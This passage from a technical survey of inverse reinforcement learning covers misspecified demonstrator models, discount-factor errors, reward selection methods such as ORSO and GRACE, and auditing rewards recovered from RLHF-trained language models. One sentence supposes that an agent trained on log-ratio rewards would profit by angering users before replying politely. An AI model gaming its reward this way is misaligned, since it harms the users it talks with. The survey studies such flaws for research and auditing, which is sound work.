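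The last two rows show Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method predicted actions best without the optimal starting point, but the rewards it learned that way were almost useless. The exact planner predicted actions worst and found the best reward. Many squares have several equally good actions, which lowers all the prediction scores, but accurate prediction was still no sign of a correct reward.

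### Demonstrators with known biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much a demonstrator's bias affects reward inference when the observer does or doesn't know about it. The study simulated eight departures from perfect rationality by changing parts of the equation that defines an optimal policy. For example, one demonstrator overestimated the chance of good outcomes, another cared about the best moment of a run instead of the total, and several were short-sighted. The observer computed an exact Bayesian posterior over 64 possible rewards in random environments with ten states. The study measured error as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward.

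An observer who treated a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one who ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior. Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1 and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The distant prize is worth 4, but a short-sighted demonstrator doesn't look that far ahead and takes the nearby one. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator with a temperature of 0.1, and we ignore discounting, that choice has a probability of about one in ten trillion when the distant prize is worth 4. The observer therefore becomes practically certain that it is worth 0 and has a log loss of about 30, compared with 0.69 for keeping the prior.

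The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was better than assuming the demonstrator planned well.

When the observer had the right model, some biases made the reward easier to infer. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight departures from rationality led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at their most informative strength. The exception was a bias that weighs losses and gains differently. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and its reward was one of four:

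| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity of the best single estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

An observer who had seen nothing would have a log loss of 1.386, so watching the driver with the longest horizon was almost useless. That driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The more short-sighted drivers revealed their preferences because they went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. These numbers are for an observer who knows exactly how far ahead the driver plans. The drivers are also simulated, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some perhaps still undiscovered.

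### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) analyse the problem in general in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator follows, each mapping a reward to a policy. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and picks a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to g if, for every R\*, every such R is equivalent to R\*. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they give the same ordering of all policies.

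| Assumed model | Demonstrators for which the optimal policies come out right | Demonstrators for which the policy ordering comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only those that fit the model exactly | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Those with a different temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Those with a different temperature |

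A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But the proof requires the same temperature in every state, so it does not cover a person who is careful at work and careless at home. The demonstrator that goes to A nine times out of ten and otherwise picks a place at random belongs in the middle column, because a Boltzmann observer gets only the best place right.

The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator makes no errors, and it can fail badly when the demonstrator does make them. In Shah and colleagues' results, the score of the network that assumed optimality dropped from 87.3 to 8.5 per cent when the demonstrator was noisy instead of optimal.

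In this framework, rewards are either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the error with a STARC distance, halved so that rewards with opposite policy orderings are at distance 1. They show that an observer who assumes a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator is guaranteed to infer a reward within a given distance of the true one only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as that model predicts for some reward within that distance of the true one.

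Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. At temperature 1, for example, a demonstrator with the reward (0.02, 0.01, 0) goes to A 33.7 per cent of the time and to C 33.0 per cent. With the opposite reward, the two percentages swap. They acknowledge that such weak preferences are unlikely, but requiring a minimum reward size doesn't rule them out, because shaping can make a reward larger without making the preference stronger.

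Small errors in recording choices distort the inferred reward much less when the demonstrator has clear preferences. If an observer records the noisy demonstrator's choices as 66, 24 and 10 per cent instead of 67, 24 and 9, the inferred reward is (1.89, 0.88, 0), which is close to the true (2, 1, 0).

### A small error in the discount factor

An error in the discount factor can be ruinous even when the demonstrator's preferences are clear. Suppose the noisy demonstrator in the three-place world has the reference reward and a discount factor of 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. Let Φ be a potential of 1 at C and 0 elsewhere. The observer may settle on the reference reward plus

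−1000 × (0.90 × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place))

This candidate reward has the following values:

| Current place | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 1 | −900 |
| C | 1,002 | 1,001 | 100 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the added term is ordinary potential shaping. An agent that goes to C loses 900 and regains 1,000 one step later, which is worth 900 at the time of the move. The candidate therefore explains the demonstrator's behaviour as well as the reference does.

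At 0.91, the 1,000 is worth 910, so every arrival at C brings a net gain of 10. The term is the same as

−1000 × (0.91 × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)) + 10 × Φ(next place)

The first part is shaping at the true discount factor and doesn't change how policies are ranked. The second part adds 10 for arriving at C, so the candidate is equivalent to the reward (2, 1, 10). An agent trained on it with a discount factor of 0.91 goes to C at every step and earns nothing under the reference, while the best policy earns 22.2. Halving the error in the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because doubling the 1,000 restores the gain of 10.

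Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs from the true one, however slightly, the observer has no guarantee of learning a reward within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward. This holds for all three standard models of the demonstrator, in any environment where actions affect where the agent goes. The zero reward is exactly 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies, so someone who ignored the demonstrations and chose the zero reward would have at least as good a guarantee.

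They prove the same for errors in the transition dynamics, where S′-redistribution takes the place of shaping, as it did on the slippery grid.

### How much the worst case matters

Like the theorems about changed environments, these theorems are about the worst reward that fits. In the example, the ruinous candidate's Euclidean length is about 500 times the reference's, so an IRL method that penalises large rewards would not choose it. If no reward could be larger than 3, the multiplier could be at most 1 instead of 1,000, and the unintended gain at C would be 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the true reward then has to be in the restricted set.

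A wrong discount factor also does no harm if the observer uses it consistently in the same environment. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward must reproduce the demonstrator's action probabilities at the assumed factor. An agent trained on that reward at that factor takes the demonstrator's most frequent actions, whichever fitting reward the observer chose. The wrong factor causes problems when someone trains the agent with the correct factor, changes the environment, or treats the reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

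Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. They test their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

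Skalse and Abate object that these results use Euclidean distance, which can be small between rewards with opposite effects. They also object that the results assume only one reward fits the data best. Many of the results also assume *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the fit worsens at some minimum rate in every direction away from the best reward. Shaping breaks this assumption because it changes the reward without changing the fit.

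The two analyses are compatible because Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the rewards that cause the problems in Skalse and Abate's theorems. Such assumptions can be reasonable. In the three-place world, if the reward depends only on the place of arrival and C is fixed at 0, no shaping is possible, and the assumed discount factor does not affect the inferred reward.

Restricting the reward doesn't remove every error, however. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize in 100 steps. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the prize is worth 2.7, and one who assumes 0.98 infers 7.5. This error can occur without extreme rewards, though it shrinks as the assumed factor gets closer to the true one. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so errors of this kind are likely in practice.

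### When a shorter horizon helps

An observer who knows the true discount factor may still do better with a smaller one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this when there were few demonstrations. Their explanation is that a far-sighted model can fit a small set of demonstrations in too many ways, while a short-sighted one is less likely to overfit but ignores distant rewards. With high probability, they bound the return lost by the learned policy by

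2M/(1 − g)² × √(log(SP/δ)/(2N)) + M(γ₀ − g)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − g))

Here γ₀ is the true discount factor and g the smaller one that the observer uses both to infer the reward and to train the policy. M is the largest possible reward, S the number of states, N the number of demonstrated actions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at factor g. The first term is the error from having too little data, and it grows with g. The second is the error from giving future rewards too little weight, and it disappears when g reaches γ₀.

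The bound describes the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing g. With γ₀ = 0.99 and g = 0.9, the second term alone is 90M, when no policy can lose more than 100M. Xu and colleagues also argue that P grows with g, starting from a single policy at g = 0. Their definition doesn't support this, because it lets the reward depend on the action. For any deterministic policy and any discount factor, some reward therefore makes that policy optimal. The first term still grows with g because (1 − g)² is in its denominator.

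Their experiments give stronger evidence. They adapted Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL to four kinds of grid tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The discount factor that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99 for both methods, on every task and with every amount of data. With few demonstrations, errors typically fell as the factor increased, then rose steeply.

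The observer can use the demonstrations to choose a factor. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of them, tried 20 factors on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the actions they had set aside. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from a factor chosen using the expert's action in every state.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Xu and colleagues measure agreement with the expert's actions, not the accuracy of the reward. They also train the policy with the same factor they use for inference, so errors in the reward can cancel. With plenty of data, the linear program made few errors even at very small factors, because it could match the expert's action in each state. At a factor of 0, the inferred reward only has to be highest for the action the expert takes. For a demonstrator that always goes to A, the reward (1, 0, 0) from Armstrong and Mindermann's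 rational explanation is enough, although it leaves B and C tied.

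## Choosing one reward among many candidates

Training an agent requires choosing one reward function, even when many fit the demonstrations. Any rule for choosing adds information that the demonstrations lack, and the quality of that information limits the quality of the choice. The added information can be a prior, an example of bad behaviour or a score for the finished task.

### Averages and worst cases

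Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider rewards that have to work in a new environment. Many methods train a policy on whichever reward that fits the demonstrations the algorithm happens to return. Worst-case methods look for the policy that minimises the largest regret over all the rewards that fit. Average-case methods, including Bayesian IRL, minimise the average regret under a prior.

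Suppose the demonstrator always went to A, and A then closes, leaving B and C. An agent trained on an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations goes to B or C depending on which reward was picked. An agent that plans for the worst case chooses between B and C at random with equal probability at each step, which limits its loss to half of what it could lose by choosing wrong. An agent that plans for the average case is indifferent if the prior treats B and C alike.

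Lazzati and Metelli think an arbitrary choice is too optimistic, and that the worst case is hard to compute and often too conservative. They prefer the average. The optimal policy for the average reward has the smallest average regret, as in Bayesian IRL, but they still have to decide which average to take.

A uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others. Suppose a road forks, with one prize on the left and a choice of two on the right, and each prize is worth a random amount. The best of the three prizes is on the right two times out of three, so under this prior most demonstrators turn right. Lazzati and Metelli change the range of possible rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. They also derive a formula for the *centroid*, the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, under each of the three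 standard behavioural models.

The bias affects the choice of reward only through states the demonstrator never visited, where its policy is unknown. Once the observer knows the whole policy, the prior probability of that policy is a common factor for all the rewards that fit, so it drops out of the average. The new range also changes the average, but treating all policies equally is no evidence that the new average is closer to what the demonstrator wants.

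### Imperfect demonstrators and a poor baseline

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, add two pieces of information: a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and an example of a bad policy. Let d list how often a policy makes each move, with later moves discounted and the total scaled to 1, so that r·d is the policy's average reward per step. If demonstrator k has frequencies d_k and falls short by at most ε_k, the reward r must satisfy

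(largest possible r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k

The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of ε. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. From this set, the method picks the reward that maximises

r·(d̄ − d_base)

Here d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' frequencies, and d_base gives the frequencies of a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. Like Ng and Russell's rule, this is a linear program that favors a wide gap, but it measures the gap to that worse policy instead of to the second-best action.

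Consider the noisy demonstrator in the three-place world, which goes to A, B and C 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With a random policy as the baseline and a reward that depends only on the place of arrival, the choice depends on the declared shortfall ε:

| Declared shortfall | Chosen reward for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.59, 0.41, 0 |
| 0.142 (correct) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
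| 0.25 | 0.85, 0.15, 0 |
| 0.34 or more | 1, 0, 0 |

Given the correct shortfall, the method returns a rescaled version of the reference reward and needs no model of the demonstrator's noise. But the shortfall is measured in the demonstrator's own reward, so knowing it exactly requires already knowing a good deal about that reward. When the shortfall is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and reducing it while monitoring performance. For a demonstrator that always goes to A, the method returns (1, 0, 0), which again leaves B and C tied.

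Kim and colleagues also prove that the method can work even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. It is enough for the demonstrators' constraints, between them, to exclude every reward under which the truly optimal policy would look bad. The proof assumes that the declared shortfalls don't exclude the true reward.

A test of this method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the correct action at only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount by which the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it dropped from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the final shortfall was 0.002 for this method and 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL.

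Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The selection rule avoids constant rewards, but the measure still doesn't show how well an agent trained on the chosen reward would perform.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent across runs with different numbers of demonstrators, worse than the 50 per cent expected from a constant reward. Maximum entropy IRL gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them used any given tool incorrectly.

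### Dividing a training budget among candidates

If a score for the finished task is available, one can train a policy on each candidate reward and keep the reward whose policy scores highest. Training every policy to the end wastes most of the computation on poor candidates. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a *bandit* problem, in which a gambler divides a budget among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its candidates are shaping rewards that a language model wrote as code, not rewards learned by IRL, but the problem of dividing computation among candidates is the same for both.

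ORSO works as follows:

1. Give each candidate its own untrained policy.
2. Pick a candidate and train its policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run.
3. Score that policy on the task, update the records and go back to step 2.
4. When the budget runs out, return the policy with the best task score, along with its reward.

The rule that worked best for step 2 tracks n, the number of training rounds each candidate has had, and d, an estimate of how much the candidate loses while learning. The rule always trains the candidate with the lowest d√n. If a candidate's average score is further below another's than d and chance can explain, the rule doubles that candidate's d. Because the rule keeps d√n roughly equal across candidates, each doubling cuts a candidate's share of the training to about a quarter.

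The guarantee concerns the task score lost relative to an optimal policy, summed over all rounds spent on a candidate. With high probability, this loss is at most

6D√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) log(K log T/δ))

for every candidate. K is the number of candidates, T the number of rounds, c a constant and δ the probability that the bound fails. The best candidate has n\* rounds of training, and D is its own total loss divided by √n\*, or a fixed minimum if that is larger. The first term is therefore usually about six times what the best candidate loses while learning, and the second allows for noise in the scores. If D stays bounded, the number of rounds spent on a candidate that remains a fixed amount below the optimum grows only about as fast as √n\*.

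The proof assumes that the best candidate has the highest cumulative score at every stage of training and that its average keeps improving. These assumptions exclude the case that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which a slower candidate overtakes one that started well and then leveled off. The evidence that the method works in that case comes from experiments.

ORSO's experiments covered six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. With the largest budget, equal to 15 normal training runs, its task scores were 56 per cent higher than those from training each candidate to the end. On one GPU, ORSO reached the level of human-written rewards about as quickly as full training of each candidate did on up to eight. Even basic bandit rules, such as trying every candidate briefly and then committing to the leader, did much better than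 fully training them all.

Rewards learned by IRL usually come without a task score, and several systems use a substitute. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) use a language model to write the performance measures from a description of the system and its goal. They found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes several runs of the whole search. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) designs rewards for a racing game. Before any training, it discards the candidates that agree least with collected preferences. A vision-language model then compares the trained agents in pairs, using videos and driving data.

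*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates the value of trained agents from recorded data, without new trials. In a moon-landing game, it favoured the most detailed of four rewards because the estimates under that reward best separated good policies from poor ones. Errors in any of these substitute methods can lead to choosing the wrong reward.

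### Evolving rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, generate the candidates from demonstrations. A language model reads some expert runs and some random ones and writes several reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search then improves them. It repeatedly picks a function, with a preference for good ones, and shows the language model its code along with states it scores badly. The language model writes a revised version, and the search keeps the best functions from each generation. The measure of quality, called *fitness*, is AIRL's training objective:

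f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

D is AIRL's discriminator, which estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. For simulated robots, the researchers also trained agents on the best function so far and added the agents' runs to the non-expert examples.

One set of tests used BabyAI, a collection of small rooms with written instructions. The table gives the success rates of the trained agents.

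| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 expert runs per task | GAIL, 2,000 expert runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, one agent | 95% | 92% | 31% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A policy trained on GRACE's reward can outperform one trained on the true reward because the true reward is given only on success, while GRACE's evolved code can also reward progress. In robot simulations with GPT-4o writing the code, GRACE scored higher than AIRL on the four-legged ant (5,707 to 4,308) but lower on the humanoid (5,809 to 6,512). Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles the long lists of numbers describing a humanoid's state poorly. Each robot task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

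Unlike a neural network, the evolved reward function is code that people can read. For example, the function for setting a timer on an Android phone gives its full 100 points as soon as the agent enters the right digits, even if the timer hasn't started, according to a comment in the code. A reader can decide whether that is what the user wanted. Sapora and colleagues found other flaws. A reward for opening two doors did not depend on the order in which the agent opened them, and a reward for sorting balls did not depend on where the agent dropped them.

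In every BabyAI task, the evolved rewards scored all expert states above all non-expert states on held-out runs. Yet the agent trained to open the door matching the key succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. The non-expert runs came from an untrained agent, which probably seldom opens any door, so a reward for opening any door could pass this test. An agent trained on that reward would have no reason to look for the matching door.

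### Low test error, high regret

A reward with a small average error on test data can still be very wrong about places the data rarely include, and training then leads the agent to those places. In the three-place world, suppose the test data come from the skilled demonstrator with a temperature of 0.2, which goes to C about once in 22,000 moves. The reward (2, 1, 10) is wrong only about C, so its average error on the data is about 0.0005. A test set of 1,000 moves has a 96 per cent chance of including no visits to C, and the measured error is then zero. An agent trained on this reward goes to C at every step and has a regret of 20, the largest possible.

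The proof of Gleave and colleagues' regret bound shows that an average error of δ limits the regret to 2Kδ/(1 − γ), where K is the coverage constant and γ is the discount factor. With K at 22,000 and γ at 0.9, guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires an average error below about 0.000002. When coverage is this thin, no realistic test set could measure an error that small. Collecting more data from the same demonstrator barely helps, whereas a few hundred random moves would reveal the error at once.

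The gap also appears in reward models, the learned functions that score a language model's responses during training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared their accuracy on test responses with the regret after optimisation. The two were correlated, but the strength of the correlation depended more on how highly the test responses ranked than on which models had written them. Accuracy is also a poor guide to learning speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy is likely to produce, training on it improves the true reward only slowly.

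### Lucky winners

Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those whose measurement errors happened to be positive. To check ORSO's choices on the ant task, Zhang and colleagues trained five policies on each of 96 candidate rewards. The top nine rewards had average task scores between 9.51 and 10.24, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.5. If all nine were equally good, chance alone would spread their averages by about 0.5 to 0.7, and the winner would look about 0.3 better than it was. The order within the top nine therefore means little. ORSO's choices included the rewards ranked first, fifth and eighth, and there is no good reason to think the fifth and eighth were worse than the first.

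Retraining the winning function with new random seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. A search like GRACE's may try about 2,000 functions against the same 16 runs, and some of them can separate experts from beginners by an irrelevant detail. Held-out runs expose details peculiar to those 16 runs, but not a detail that all the runs share, such as the fact that only experts open doors.

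### Screening with a stand-in

With a reference reward, one can measure each candidate's distance from it before training anything, and Nyanhongo and colleagues propose this as a first screening. If the reference takes too much work to evaluate, one can use a stand-in at distance ε from it. By the triangle inequality, each measured distance is off by at most ε, so the order of two candidates is certain to be right only if their measured distances differ by more than 2ε.

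The table illustrates this with (2, 1.5, 0) used in place of the reference reward (2, 1, 0). The EPIC distance between them is 0.14 when all nine moves are weighted equally.

| Candidate | Distance from stand-in | Possible distance from reference | Actual distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled and shaped copy | 0.14 | 0 to 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.26 |
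| 2, 0, 1 (swapped) | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.76 | 0.50 |
| −2, −1, 0 (negated) | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1 | 1 |

The stand-in correctly rules out the swapped and negated rewards in favour of the copy. But it ranks (1, 2, 0) slightly above (1, 0, 0), while the reference ranks (1, 2, 0) far below. A stand-in this rough can be used to reject bad candidates but not to rank the middling ones.

### Agreement without a reference

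When no reference reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the candidates by their distances from each other. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. A researcher could also study one member of a cluster closely and use the regret bound to extend the conclusions to its neighbours.

The argument works if the methods make independent mistakes, but they often share data and assumptions. For the demonstrator that always goes to A, the linear program with a moderate penalty, maximum entropy IRL, and Kim and colleagues' rule all rank A first and B and C equal. So does Abbeel and Ng's feature matching if it starts from a random policy. These four rewards are at EPIC distance 0 from one another and 0.26 from the reference. They agree because the demonstrations contain no choice between B and C. If feature matching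 instead starts from the policy of always going to C, it happens to return a reward equivalent to the reference, so the correct reward would be alone in its cluster.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar problem when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to judge the resulting policy. The evaluation then tends to fail in the same cases as the training. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they use different sources, such as demonstrations for one and stated preferences for another.

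### A choice among six rewards

Suppose the reference is available and the candidates are the five in the table above and the former stand-in, (2, 1.5, 0). Training a policy on each candidate while A is open leaves four of them tied. The copy, (2, 1.5, 0), (1, 0, 0) and the swapped reward all send the agent to A for a return of 20, however the training budget is divided. Of these four, EPIC ranks the copy first and (2, 1.5, 0) second. The copy is then a safe choice even if A closes, as long as the discount factor stays at 0.9.

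Without the reference, the record of a demonstrator that always goes to A rules out only (1, 2, 0) and the negated reward. Averaging the other four candidates, after removing shaping and rescaling them to the same size, puts B above C, but only because two of the four rank B higher and one ranks C higher. Adding two more candidates like the swapped reward would reverse the result without adding any information about the demonstrator. Choosing the most central candidate, the one whose greatest distance from any other candidate is smallest, doesn't help either, because that candidate is (1, 0, 0), which leaves B and C tied.

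Observing the demonstrator once more helps more than any of these rules. Closing A, as in Amin and Singh's approach, would rule out the swapped reward. Either the copy or (2, 1.5, 0) could then be used while A is closed, because an agent goes to B under both. They differ only in how they rank gambles, so the demonstrator's choices between Amin and Singh's lotteries would show which is correct. If nobody can observe the demonstrator again, an agent that tosses a coin between B and C loses 5 on average, whether the reference or the swapped reward is correct, while an agent that commits to one of them loses either nothing or 10.

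## Rewards recovered from language models, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can look up the true reward of a taxi driver or a laboratory animal, so a reward inferred from their behaviour is hard to check. Language models are an exception when researchers do the training themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training, engineers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can infer a reward from the language model's responses alone and compare it with the reward model, which can score any text. If a method passes this test, an auditor could try it on a language model whose reward model is secret.

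### Text as a sequence of choices

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. For example, the action "is" changes the state from "The color of the sky" to "The color of the sky is". The transition dynamics are known and deterministic, because the chosen token always goes at the end. Only the reward is unknown, so engineers have to infer it from human data. In this view, RLHF is already a form of IRL. The studies below add a second inference, from the finished model back to the reward.

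*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a version without discounting, in which every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response. Because outcomes are certain and the discount factor is known, two of the usual sources of ambiguity are absent, but potential shaping remains. Without discounting, shaping changes a response's total reward by the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. If all finished responses have a potential of zero, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. Shaping can still move reward from one token to another, so demonstrations can't show which token earned it. Treating the whole response as a single action avoids this problem, and *From r to Q* (2024) contrasts this view with the token-by-token one. The studies below all recover a score for the whole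 response.

### What the change in probabilities reveals

RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here y is a response, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is averaged over the responses that π writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution:

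π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we call this policy π\*, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It has the same form as maximum entropy IRL's path model, except that the starting model's probabilities replace the equal weights for all paths.

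Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of the response. The second is unknown but the same for every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards differing only by such a constant lead to the same trained model. An observer who doesn't know β also can't recover the scale of the reward.

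Suppose a model receives angry and friendly messages and can give only two replies, one polite and one rude. The reference reward is 1 for polite and 0 for rude, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a polite reply by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Message | Reply | Probability before training | Probability after training | β × log ratio | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Polite | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1 |
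| Angry | Rude | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.72 | 0 |
| Friendly | Polite | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Friendly | Rude | 0.10 | 0.015 | −0.95 | 0 |

For each message, the log-ratio scores of the two replies differ by exactly 1, the correct amount. But although both polite replies are worth 1, one scores 0.28 and the other, the reply to a friendly message, scores 0.05, because it was already likely and its probability could not rise much. Rewards of 11 and 10 for the replies to friendly messages would have produced the same trained model.

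Because the constant is unknown, we therefore can't compare responses to different prompts or set a fixed cut-off for an acceptable response. This is harmless as long as the model can't influence which prompts it gets. In a conversation, though, its replies affect what the user writes next, so an agent trained to get high log ratios over several turns would benefit from making the user angry before replying politely.

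### Inferring the reward from samples

Someone who can read off both models' probabilities can compute the log ratio directly. An auditor may have only their responses, so the studies fit a separate reward to samples. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, take one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, all to the same prompt, and train a network to pick out the trained model's response. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that response i is the right one is

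exp(Rᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

where R is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Adding a constant for the prompt changes nothing, so neither Z(x) nor the starting model's probabilities have to be known.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same rule, with one alternative instead of four, and infers a Bayesian posterior over the weights of a linear reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward that scores non-toxic responses above toxic ones by a wide margin, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties.

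| Study | Models | Reference reward | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Accuracy against human toxicity labels | 84% and 89% |
| Bou and colleagues | Several, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier | Share of pairs in which the trained model's response scores higher | 75% to 77% for the two Llama 3 models |
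| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Helpfulness reward model | The same | 73% |
| Patel and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Distance between standardised scores | 0.63 to 0.85 for their own variants |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Rank correlation of scores | 0.81 to 0.89 |

### Agreement on labels and rankings

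Joselowitz and colleagues report accuracy against human labels, not against the reference reward. In their appendix, the reward recovered from the larger model agrees with the reference reward on only 72 per cent of 500 test sentences. The breakdown implies that the recovered reward is right on about 85 per cent of these sentences and the reference reward on about 83 per cent. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 73 per cent of sentences if their mistakes were unrelated. The recovered reward therefore seems to have learned to identify toxicity but not to reproduce the reference reward's particular errors, which an auditor would most want to find.

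The training data may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues describe drawing toxic and non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500 labelled ones to learn a reward from "perfect demonstrations". A reward fitted to labelled sentences can distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences because of the labels, regardless of what the language model has learned. The larger model's behaviour also suggests this, since that model yielded the more accurate reward even though RLHF lowered its rate of toxic responses only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent.

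In the same study, saving the reward after each of 60 passes through the data gave 60 reward functions from one run. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently, some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a user can choose the reward that suits the task. But the demonstrations don't favour any of the eight, so the choice would reflect the user's preferences rather than the model's.

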